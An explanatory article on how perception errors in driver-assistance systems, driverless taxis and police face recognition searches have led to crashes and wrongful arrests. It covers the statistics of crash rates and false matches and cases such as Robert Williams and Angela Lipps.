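On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in the Florida Keys with Autopilot engaged when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car passed a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技 (2026) summarised these facts in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡*, based on a report by the website Electrek.

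The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla blamed McGee alone, pointing out that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. Jurors could hold Tesla partly liable for how it sold Autopilot and where it let people use it, whatever the cameras had detected, so their division of responsibility doesn't show that a network misclassified the Tahoe.

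The case is still on appeal. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court in July 2026 to overturn the verdict or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that in November Tesla was urging the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, had caused the collision.

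### Ford and Xiaomi

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on highways, as long as they keep watching the road. In 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary vehicles at night within eight days of each other, and three people died.

In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February, a Mach-E going more than 70 mph hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the middle lane. Another motorist, who had avoided the Honda, told investigators that its tail lights and hazard lights were off, according to WTOP News' *Systems that allow drivers to take their hands off the wheel* (2026). The navigation system had distracted the Mach-E's driver, who received two alerts to watch the road in the half-minute before the crash. The NTSB found that the main cause was the driver's distraction and overreliance on driver assistance. It also found that BlueCruise contributed by not detecting the Honda,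 and that the emergency braking did not respond, according to CarComplaints.com's *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*.

In Philadelphia on 3 March, a Mach-E travelling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone hit a stopped Hyundai, which struck a Toyota in front of it. The crash killed the drivers of both stopped cars, who had got out. The NTSB concluded that the Mach-E's driver was intoxicated, using a phone and relying too much on BlueCruise. Neither she nor the car braked or steered away. The published accounts don't say whether the software failed to detect the Hyundai or detected it but did not brake.

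Ford noted that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", as Skores (2026) reported in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. NHTSA made a similar argument about Williston. The San Antonio finding supports the view that a system may have no faulty part and still miss a stationary car that anyone watching the road would hope to see.

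Three university students died on 29 March 2025 when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on an expressway in China's Anhui province. According to data released by Xiaomi, the car was travelling at 116 km/h under driver assistance when the system detected an obstacle, sounded a warning and began to slow down. The driver took over about one second later, and the car hit the barrier at roughly 97 km/h, within a few seconds of the warning. By this account, the software recognised the obstruction too late for a person to take over safely. The timeline comes from the manufacturer, so it deserves some caution, particularly on why the warning came so late.

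### Driverless taxis

A company whose taxis have no driver cannot attribute a crash to its customer's inattention. The most serious case in which a driverless taxi's own error clearly injured someone happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

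Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, found that the software had detected the woman before the impact but then lost track of her. The software classified the collision as a side impact, which it was programmed to respond to by pulling over. It did not detect her under the car, although one camera had recorded her legs. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on.

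Perception errors account for much of the harm in this case. If the software had recognised where she was, the taxi would probably have stayed where it had stopped and not dragged her, though she would still have been hit twice. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responded after a collision.

Other crashes have involved driverless taxis that showed no sign of error. In January 2025 a speeding car with a human driver ran into a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco and killed a man. One of the stopped vehicles was an empty taxi operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. This crash belongs in a count of fatal crashes involving driverless cars, but it is not evidence about whether Waymo's perception system works.

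### What counts and rates can show

In June 2026, a Tesla in Katy, Texas, ran into a house at more than 70 mph and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that FSD had been on before the crash, but the NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator fully (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). Early reports that a system was engaged can be wrong, and even a correct report doesn't show that the software made a mistake, because another driver may have caused the crash or the Tesla's driver may have taken over seconds before. In its July letter, NHTSA includes any poor-visibility crash in which FSD was on at any point in the 15 seconds before.

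Condon found in NHTSA's records that by July 2026 the agency had opened 46 special investigations over a decade into crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance or self-driving technology, and that more than a dozen of those crashes were fatal. Wider tallies that draw on news reports and court testimony had reached 65 deaths by October 2025. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson added three fatal crashes from partly redacted federal filings (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). Investigators can use these counts to decide where to look, but can't determine from them how many people died because of a perception error.

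Crash counts can also be incomplete. The NTSB noted in the BlueCruise case that no federal rule requires driver assistance systems to record data in a crash. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying FSD crashes uniformly, and the agency believes that some went unreported as a result.

After Williston, Tesla said that Brown's was the first known death in more than 130 million miles on Autopilot, compared with one death per 94 million miles for all vehicles in the United States. The Autopilot figure is very uncertain because it rests on one death. If fatal crashes occur independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how much a count of rare events varies by chance. For one observed death, the usual 95% interval for the expected number runs from 0.025 to 5.57. Dividing 130 million miles by those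 figures gives a range for the true rate of one death per 5.1 billion miles to one per 23 million.

Counting one more death would also have reversed Tesla's comparison with the American average. Gao Yaning died in Handan, China, in January 2016 when his Model S hit a street sweeper, and Chinese media later reported that Tesla had admitted Autopilot was on. Including his death makes the rate one death per 65 million miles, which is worse than the average.

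In its report on Williston, NHTSA stated that the crash rate of Teslas fell by almost 40% after the installation of Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane. According to a footnote, the figures include all miles driven before and after installation, whether or not the driver was using Autopilot, and the agency later clarified that it had not assessed how effective the feature was. Quality Control Systems, a research firm that obtained the underlying data through a lawsuit, reported in 2019 that the mileage records were incomplete for most of the cars. Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate had risen by 59%. This result removes most of the reason to believe the 40% figure, but it is poor evidence that Autosteer made driving more dangerous, because the smaller group may not represent the rest.

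In its own comparison for the third quarter of 2025, Tesla claimed one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use, against about one per 702,000 miles for American drivers in general. Autopilot miles are mostly highway miles, where crashes are rarer per mile, and Teslas are newer than the average car. Tesla also counts crashes severe enough to trigger an airbag or similar restraint, while the national figure uses a different definition. A fair test would compare similar cars, roads and weather, and count the same kinds of crash.

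Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers on surface streets in the same cities, and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Independent checks matter because the company's employees wrote the study and the human figures include an adjustment for crashes that nobody reported to the police. But the difference is large, and these objections seem unlikely to explain all of it. The study covers too few miles to show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate. At the American average of one death per 94 million miles, human drivers would have caused fewer than one death over the distance studied. Waymo would have needed about 280 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below that average.

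In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage under FSD, under Autopilot and under manual control. If the agency publishes the answer, outsiders will be able to calculate some of these rates. But a crash rate for driver assistance measures the software and the driver together. If FSD fails to detect a stopped truck and the driver brakes in time, the perception error doesn't appear in the crash figures.

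## How does a face recognition search point to the wrong person?

Unlike an error by a car's software, which can injure someone within seconds, an error in a face recognition search harms nobody until a person acts on it. Before acting, that person has usually looked at two faces that really are alike, because the software picks out the most similar face it can find.

### From a photograph to a list of candidates

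Police usually start with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person from a security camera, a phone or social media. The software handles it in four steps:

1. It finds the face and the eyes, so that it can bring every face to the same size and position.
2. A neural network turns the face into a template, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them.
3. The software compares this template with the template of each photograph in a database. Each comparison gives a similarity score, a number saying how alike the two faces are according to the network.
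4. The software ranks the photographs by score and returns the highest as a candidate list.

Training adjusts the network's weights until photographs of the same person give similar templates and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests commercial face recognition software, reported in 2019 "massive gains in accuracy" between 2013 and 2018. NIST attributed the gains to deep neural networks replacing older methods, so recent police searches very probably use deep neural networks.

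Three-number templates are enough to show how the ranking works. Suppose the software scores two templates by multiplying them number by number and adding the results. The probe's template is (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the database holds three people:

- Person A, with the template (0.6, 0.8, 0), scores 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96.
- Person B, with (0, 0.6, 0.8), scores 0 + 0.36 + 0 = 0.36.
- Person C, with (−0.6, 0, 0.8), scores −0.48 + 0 + 0 = −0.48.

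The search puts A first on the candidate list, and would do so whether A was the culprit or the culprit had never been in the database. Police can also set a minimum score, or threshold, as engineers do for a pedestrian detector. A threshold of 0.9 would have kept A on this list, while 0.97 would have left the list empty.

The consequences of a false match, a result that links images of two different people, depend on the purpose of the comparison:

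- In a one-to-one check, a phone or passport gate compares a face with a stored picture of the person its user claims to be. A false match lets an impostor through.
- In a search of stored photographs, police compare one probe with a whole database to put a name to an unknown face. A false match gives them the wrong name.
- With live alerts, cameras compare each passer-by with a list of people the police are looking for. A false match may lead an officer to stop the wrong person, who can at least show identification on the spot.

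British police also run searches using a photograph an officer takes of someone in front of them. The Home Office calls this operator initiated facial recognition in its guide *Police use of facial recognition*.

A false match in a search of stored photographs may harm people whose pictures the police already hold, as Britain's National Physical Laboratory noted in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), even if they were nowhere near the crime. It does no direct harm to the unknown person in the probe image.

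### When the culprit is not in the database

Without a threshold, the software fills the candidate list whether or not the culprit's picture is in the database. If it isn't, every face on the list belongs to someone else. The National Physical Laboratory ran thousands of searches for people it had left out of the database, and most of the candidates belonged to the same demographic group as the person being searched for. The top candidate will therefore often resemble the culprit and also fit a witness's description of the culprit's sex and ethnicity.

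In a Florida lawsuit quoted in Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*, the ACLU argued that an innocent candidate will, "by algorithmic design, resemble the actual perpetrator". An officer who compares the two photographs and sees a likeness learns little from it, because the software chose the candidate for that likeness.

Adding photographs of strangers to the database makes the closest wrong match look more like the culprit. In a database of a hundred strangers, the closest face may plainly be someone else's, but a database of ten million probably includes somebody who could pass for the culprit in a blurred picture.

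The wrong person can also get a high similarity score. Reason magazine described a case where software flagged a man as an 85% match for a suspect in Florida, although his time cards showed he was at work in another state. The 85% measures how alike the two images are on that software's scale. The chance that they show the same person also depends on how many other people are in the database and whether the culprit is among them.

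### Ten false matches from ten million photographs

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. If the rate is one in a million and police search ten million photographs, none of them of the culprit, the expected number of false matches is 10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10.

The chance of at least one false match takes another step. Each comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − FMR, where FMR is the false match rate. If the comparisons are independent, all N of them avoid one with probability (1 − FMR)ᴺ. The chance that a search returns at least one false match is therefore 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ, the formula in NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*. With a false match rate of one in a million, it gives these results:

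| Photographs in the database | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 180,000 | 0.18 | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

Suppose that face recognition software wrongly matches only one pair of strangers in a million and never misses a correct match. Police use it to run two searches of ten million photographs each, one with the culprit in the database and one without. Each search returns about 10 strangers, so the two searches together return about 21 faces, including the culprit's. A face picked at random from the 21 has about a 5% chance of being the right one.

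A threshold that works at a passport gate can produce too many false matches to be useful in a search. In *FRTE Demographics*, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold for one-to-one comparisons so that three in 100,000 pairs of different people match falsely. A search of ten million photographs at that threshold would give up to 300 false matches. A mixed database would give fewer, because NIST pairs people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, who are easier to confuse with one another.

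The formula applies to software that compares the probe separately with each photograph, as most algorithms do. NIST warns that a significant minority work differently, and that some adjust their scores so that a larger database does not produce more false positives. A British test of Corsight's live facial recognition software fits the formula well. The software gave a false positive for one face in 5,700 with a list of 18,000 images, and for one in 57,000 with a list of 1,800, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

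### Nine incorrect alerts in Western Australia

Police in Western Australia tested live face recognition from June to October 2026, with cameras on or near a marked police vehicle. By September they had scanned 905,117 faces and received 209 alerts, eight of them incorrect, as reported in Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*. That is 0.0009% of faces but 3.8% of alerts. The final figures are in Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, which puts the number of incorrect alerts at nine. The rate looks very different depending on the total that one divides by:

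| Total | Number | Incorrect alerts as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 292 | 3.1% |
| Faces scanned | 1,380,882 | 0.00065% |
| Comparisons with the alert list | About 5.5 billion | About one in 600 million |

The number of comparisons is an estimate that assumes the alert list stayed at around 4,000 people, the size given near the start of the trial in Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*.

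The police publish the rate of false alerts per face and describe it as showing a high level of accuracy. That is the right figure for a passer-by who wants to know the chance of setting off a false alert, but an officer who has just received an alert needs the rate per alert, which was about one false alert in 32. Western Australia's rules partly address this by requiring officers to check every alert and not allowing an arrest based on an alert alone.

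The share of alerts that are false depends heavily on how many people on the watchlist walk past the cameras. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology reports that London's Metropolitan Police received 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which ten were false. A British Transport Police pilot at London stations scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false, as the campaign group Big Brother Watch reported in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). In both cases about 0.0003% of faces set off a false alert, but 0.5% of the Metropolitan Police's alerts were false, compared with 100% of the transport police's. One alert is too small a sample to reliably estimate the transport police's rate over a longer period.

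None of these figures includes people on the list whom the software missed. In an Essex Police experiment with paid actors, the software correctly identified only 50.7% of those on the list at the threshold normally used, Biometric Update reported. At a higher threshold, it would have missed even more.

The Western Australian rates also don't carry over to searches of stored photographs. The British police's national database holds about 19 million photographs, so one search of it involves as many comparisons as 4,750 people walking past the Australian cameras. Even at one false match per 600 million comparisons, about 3% of searches would return a false match.

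### Differences between groups of people

*Gender Shades* (2018), the best-known early study of how accuracy varies with skin colour and sex, tested programs that label a face as male or female, not face search. The researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and ran the photographs through three commercial programs. The programs mislabelled at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women.

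These percentages are not false match rates, because guessing someone's sex is a different task from deciding whether two pictures show the same person. But the study prompted NIST to examine how face matching varies between groups, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

A December 2019 NIST study tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs. In one-to-one comparisons, it found that false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Differences in false negatives, where an algorithm fails to match two pictures of the same person, were much smaller.

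The institute tested one-to-many searches on an FBI database of 1.6 million American police mugshots. False positives were more common for African American women (Price, 2019, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*). Not every algorithm showed this difference, and the fairest were also among the most accurate.

NIST has since explained that the two kinds of error have different causes. False negatives depend strongly on the picture. For example, a camera that underexposes dark skin makes it harder to match two photographs of the same dark-skinned person. False positives come mainly from real similarity between faces and occur even in pristine images. They are more common in one group when the algorithm gives higher scores to pairs of strangers from that group than to pairs from other groups, because more of those pairs then pass a single threshold. This can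 happen if the training photographs include too few people from that group, and better cameras would not fix it.

### The test of Britain's police database

In December 2025 the Home Office published a test of the software that British police use to search their national database. The software, made by Cognitec, dates from 2020, and the company has updated it several times since. The National Physical Laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, including actors, extras and police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. These were divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people.

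In 3,513 searches, the database included another picture of the volunteer. With no threshold, the correct picture came first in 3,510 of them. In another 3,914 searches, the database had no picture of the volunteer, so any candidate above the threshold was a false positive. The hit rate in the table is the share of searches for people in the database that returned the right person.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False positives, everyone | False positives, white women | False positives, Black women |
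|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, false positives were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women. The ratio was 12 at 0.75 and about 5 at 0.70. The ratio at 0.80 is very uncertain because the white women's rate was so close to zero, but the laboratory found that the differences by ethnicity at that threshold were very unlikely to be due to chance. Younger people also had more false positives than those over 41. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false positive, but the software then found 98% of the Asian people, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people in the database.

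The laboratory also estimated who would wrongly appear as the top candidate if the people in the probes had the same demographic mix as people arrested by police, but none were in the database. White men account for 69% of those arrests but would make up only 29% of the wrong top candidates at a threshold of 0.70. Asian men account for 7% of arrests and would make up 27%. Some of this gap arises because the test database had equal numbers from each group, while the real one presumably contains far more white men. With no threshold, white men's share rose to 47%, but every search then returned someone.

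### Thresholds and poor pictures in practice

Police chiefs learned of these differences in 2024, a year before the Home Office published them. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, then lowered it within about a month because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey cite council documents showing that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%.

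It is hard to tell whether the police lost mostly good leads or bad ones. On the laboratory's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 eliminated the false positives and only about 7% of the correct matches. If police pictures were equally clear, most of the lost leads would probably have pointed to the wrong people. But police pictures are often much worse, which lowers the scores of correct matches too, so the higher threshold may have removed many useful leads.

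The Home Office and the council refused to disclose the threshold now in use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test states that the police's setting returns the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reached that rate, and they produced false positives in at least 2.7% of searches for people who were not in the database. The real database is about a hundred times the size of the one in the test, so the false positive rate in real searches may be much higher.

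The volunteers' faces were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. In security camera footage, a face may be small, blurred or turned away. A poor picture can lower the culprit's score until strangers rank higher, or until the score falls below the threshold and the list contains only strangers. The police inspectorate for England and Wales found in 2026 that blurred photographs and frames with several faces made results less reliable, according to UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*. Even in the laboratory's good photographs, a small face in the background sometimes caused a false recognition.

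The inspectorate could not establish with certainty that the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest in Britain, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

### How much better are the best algorithms?

Supporters of face recognition object that such results come from weak or outdated software. The Security Industry Association, a trade body, made this argument about NIST's 2019 study in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*. It pointed out that NIST had named six suppliers whose search algorithms showed no detectable differences in false positive rates between demographic groups.

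Later results largely support the objection. In NIST's one-to-many report of July 2024, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed only 0.15% of people in the database while giving a false positive in one search per thousand, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). To achieve that false positive rate, an algorithm that compares the probe with each of 12 million photographs can confuse no more than about one pair of strangers in 12 billion.

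NIST's latest results, from August 2026, include mugshot searches of a database of 12 million people. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its algorithm ranked first in those searches and that, in a test with visa and border photographs, it made more than 40% fewer identification errors than the company's 2025 entry. This is the company's own account, and ranking first does not show how many errors remain. Mugshots are also posed and well lit, unlike most pictures of a crime.

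Live systems have improved too. South Wales Police received 2,632 alerts at a football final in Cardiff in 2017, and 2,554 of them were wrong. By 2022 incorrect alerts had fallen to zero, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time*.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) provides the most direct comparison with the Cognitec software. The laboratory tested the algorithm the Home Office chose as the replacement, using the same volunteers and custody photographs. Across a wide range of thresholds, the algorithm found every person in the database and returned no false positives, so its results did not differ between groups.

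Differences appeared when the laboratory moved the threshold far outside that range. At a low threshold that gave false positives in 5% of searches, the false positive rate was 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those over 41. Differences by ethnicity were not statistically significant at that threshold. At a very high threshold, the algorithm found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women.

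A perfect score on 401 volunteers does not rule out rare errors. If a test of n independent cases produces no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Pictures of the same person tend to succeed or fail together, so each volunteer counts as one case, which gives an upper limit of about 0.7%. This limit applies to clear photographs and a database of 180,000, and the national database is about a hundred times larger.

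The replacement should still be much better, because the laboratory gave both algorithms the same test and the old one made errors at every threshold. But police had not yet adopted it for the national database when the inspectorate reported in November 2026. The Home Office had put the number of searches with the old software at about 25,000 a month.

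## How did false matches turn into arrests?

In 2018, a security camera recorded a shoplifter in a Shinola watch store in Detroit. A face recognition search linked the video to the driving licence photograph of Robert Williams, who lived in a suburb, according to the Associated Press report printed in The Gander (2024). Police put his picture in a photo line-up, and a witness picked him. Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times that the witness was a security contractor who had reviewed the store's video.

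Officers arrested Williams in front of his family in January 2020. After a night in custody, he saw two images from the store's video and replied, "No, this is not me," according to Jones (2026) in the University of Memphis Law Review. He spent 30 hours in detention. He had been driving home from work at the time of the theft, and the prosecutor's office later apologised, according to the news site TechYes. The police department blamed "sloppy investigative work". When Detroit's officers used face recognition against Williams, the city had no policy on it and had not trained them in the dangers of misusing it, according to the ACLU's case page, *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

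### Why the line-up did not catch the error

In a line-up, police mix the suspect's photograph with pictures of people they know to be innocent, called fillers. This is a real test only if an innocent suspect has no special reason to stand out. If police wrongly suspect a man because of a number plate, he probably looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do. An unsure witness is then as likely to pick any one of the fillers as to pick him, and if the witness picks a filler, police know the witness is mistaken.

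An innocent man found by a face search resembles the culprit. Police then fill the rest of the line-up with people who resemble him rather than the culprit, as the ACLU pointed out in a complaint quoted by Reason. His face is therefore probably the closest to the culprit's, and a witness who looks for the closest face will pick him.

Suppose, using invented figures, that police hold 100 line-ups and the suspect is the culprit in 20 of them. Witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time, which makes 12 correct picks. They pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time if police found him through evidence unrelated to his looks, and 40% of the time if a face search found him. The 80 line-ups with an innocent suspect would then produce 8 wrong picks in the first case and 32 in the second.

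| How police found the suspects | Guilty suspects picked | Innocent suspects picked | Share of picks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence unrelated to looks | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 60% |
| Face recognition search | 12 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 27% |

Before the line-up, each suspect has a 20% chance of being guilty. A witness's pick triples that chance if the suspect was found through other evidence, but barely raises it if the suspect was found through a face search. A detective or judge who overlooks this will count the match and the witness's pick as separate pieces of evidence, although both may rest on the same resemblance. The line-up in Williams's case added even less than usual, because the witness was a contractor working from the video, who compared much the same two pictures as the software had.

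The ACLU calls this a "rigged lineup". The reasoning is sound, but the strength of the effect can't be measured from the publicly known arrests, because police usually don't make an arrest when a witness rejects the software's candidate.

### What Detroit agreed to change

Williams sued, and the city settled on 28 June 2024. Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000, as White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. It also accepted detailed rules, set out in the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024):

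- Police may not hold a line-up on the strength of a match alone. They first need independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime.
- A match and a witness's pick together are never enough for an arrest warrant. The detective must document other evidence, and two supervisors must approve the application.
- The line-up may not include the photograph that the search returned, and officers may not tell the witness about the match.
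- The witness sees one photograph at a time and must state how confident he or she is.
- Staff must record the quality of the probe image, and how many other photographs of the candidate were in the database but did not come up. If prosecutors charge anyone in the case, they receive these records.

The requirement for independent evidence provides most of the protection against wrongful arrest. Using a different photograph of the candidate helps only a little, since the new picture still shows a person who resembles the culprit. Showing the photographs one by one discourages a witness from choosing whichever one looks most like the culprit. Recording which photographs of the candidate the search missed also helps, because if the database holds five pictures of someone and the search returned only one, the likeness may come from that picture's angle or lighting.

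Detroit also had to review its cases from 2017 to 2023 and notify a prosecutor of any arrest made without independent evidence, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

Detroit had tried weaker rules before. After Williams's arrest, its police department wrote a face recognition policy that required three independent sign-offs, the department told Michigan Public for *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). In February 2023, Detroit officers nonetheless arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for carjacking. The police chief then announced that detectives must have other evidence that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity" to commit the crime. Each known wrongful arrest of this kind in Detroit resulted from a line-up based on a match, according to the ACLU of Michigan's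 *Facial Recognition*.

### The known cases

In April 2026 the ACLU of Maryland called Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma the fourteenth person publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States because police relied on a false match. By June the ACLU had identified at least 15 such people.

That count includes only known cases. A case can take years to become public. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, almost five years before the ACLU publicised her case. The ACLU alleges that the Maryland officers did not tell the court about the face recognition search when they applied for warrants, StateScoop reported. An innocent person who pleads guilty may never be counted, and Phil Mayor, an ACLU lawyer, told ABC News that people charged after a match and a line-up often face heavy pressure to plead guilty. Counting a case also requires judging that the match led to the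 arrest, which police sometimes dispute.

The table lists eight of the better-documented arrests. Woodruff's details come from Insurance Journal (2025), and Jason Killinger's come from IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest*. Unlike the others, Killinger's case began when a casino's own system flagged him as a "100% match" for a banned customer.

| Person and year of arrest | Place | Time in custody | What cleared the person |
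|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams, 2020 | Detroit | 30 hours | He was driving home from work |
| Kimberlee Williams, 2021 | Oklahoma, for crimes in Maryland | About 6 months | She was in Oklahoma at the time |
| Porcha Woodruff, 2023 | Detroit | 10 hours | Police admitted she was the wrong suspect |
| Jason Killinger, 2023 | Reno, Nevada | About 11 hours | Authorities found that he was not the banned customer |
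| Robert Dillon, 2024 | Fort Myers, for a crime in Jacksonville Beach, Florida | One night | Proof that he was at work that day |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio, 2025 | Florida, for a crime in Kentucky | 15 days | Proof that he was working in Nebraska |
| Angela Lipps, 2025 | Tennessee, for crimes in North Dakota | 163 days | Bank records of purchases in Tennessee |
| Jalil Richardson, 2026 | North Carolina, for a crime in Jacksonville, Florida | 86 days | Timesheets from his job in North Carolina |

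The longest detentions all followed arrests in one state on a warrant from another. In these cases, the suspect has to wait for a transfer, and the evidence and the detective are hundreds of miles away.

Most of the people wrongfully arrested are people of colour, and Black people are the largest group, according to Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, who spoke to Action News Jax. One exception is Kimberlee Williams, who is white. The overall pattern fits the higher false positive rates that laboratories have measured for some groups. But about 15 cases are too few to show how much of it comes from the software and how much from the police, who decide whose pictures to search for and whose to keep on file.

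### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025 someone used a fake US Army identity card to take thousands of dollars from banks in North Dakota. Police in West Fargo searched for the suspect with Clearview AI, a service with more than 60 billion images from websites and social media. PPC Land quoted Dave Zibolski, the police chief in neighbouring Fargo, as saying that the service "identified a potential suspect with similar features to Angela Lipps". Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Elizabethton, Tennessee, says she had never been to North Dakota or on an aeroplane.

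Zibolski said that his own officers then took "additional investigative steps independent of AI". One step was to compare the match with Lipps's driving licence photograph and social media pictures, according to *Fargo Facial Recognition Misidentification Jailed Tennessee Woman for Nearly Six Months*, a summary of the public records by the news aggregator Particle.news. The software had already selected Lipps because she resembled the suspect, so this comparison was not an independent check. Nobody from the department contacted Lipps before her arrest.

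Published accounts of her detention range from "almost four months" to about half a year, mostly because the shorter figure covers only her time in a Tennessee jail. US marshals arrested her on 14 July 2025, and she spent 108 days in that jail, the period that Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026) gives as "almost four months". This matches FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*, which reports that she was moved to North Dakota at the end of October. Investigators did not interview her in any depth until 19 December. The case against her ended on 24 December, and she left jail at about the same time. That makes 163 days, or five months and ten days, so "more than five months" in Fox News' *Facial recognition error wrongfully imprisons grandmother* is accurate, and "nearly six months" is rounded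 up.

Her lawyer cleared her with bank records showing she was buying things in Tennessee during the fraud, as Gall (2026) reported in *Innocent grandmother spends more than 5 months in jail for AI error*. Police could have looked for such records in July. The ACLU lawyer Nathan Wessler told the television network A&E that police also had the culprit's fingerprints and DNA, neither of which depends on what a person looks like.

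Lipps has sued the city of Fargo and detective Lucas Heck for $10 million. The complaint alleges that police treated the match as sufficient grounds for an arrest, without corroborating evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). No court has yet ruled on that allegation.

### Jalil Richardson

Police in Jacksonville, Florida, had two witnesses as well as a face recognition match. On 2 April 2025 a man bought a car from a stranger outside a supermarket and later learned that it was stolen. An investigator ran a face recognition search using the supermarket's security video and a fake Georgia identity card, as a Charlotte television station reported in *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice*. The search linked them to Jalil Richardson, who lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, with a score of 85%. The buyer and his brother,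 who had also been at the sale, separately picked Richardson from a line-up.

Richardson learned of the warrant when he called the police to his home about an unrelated disturbance, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his freedom, home, job*. He spent 86 days in jail, 33 in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville. Prosecutors dropped the case after his lawyer produced timesheets showing he was at work, nearly 400 miles away, when the car changed hands. He says he lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children because of the arrest.

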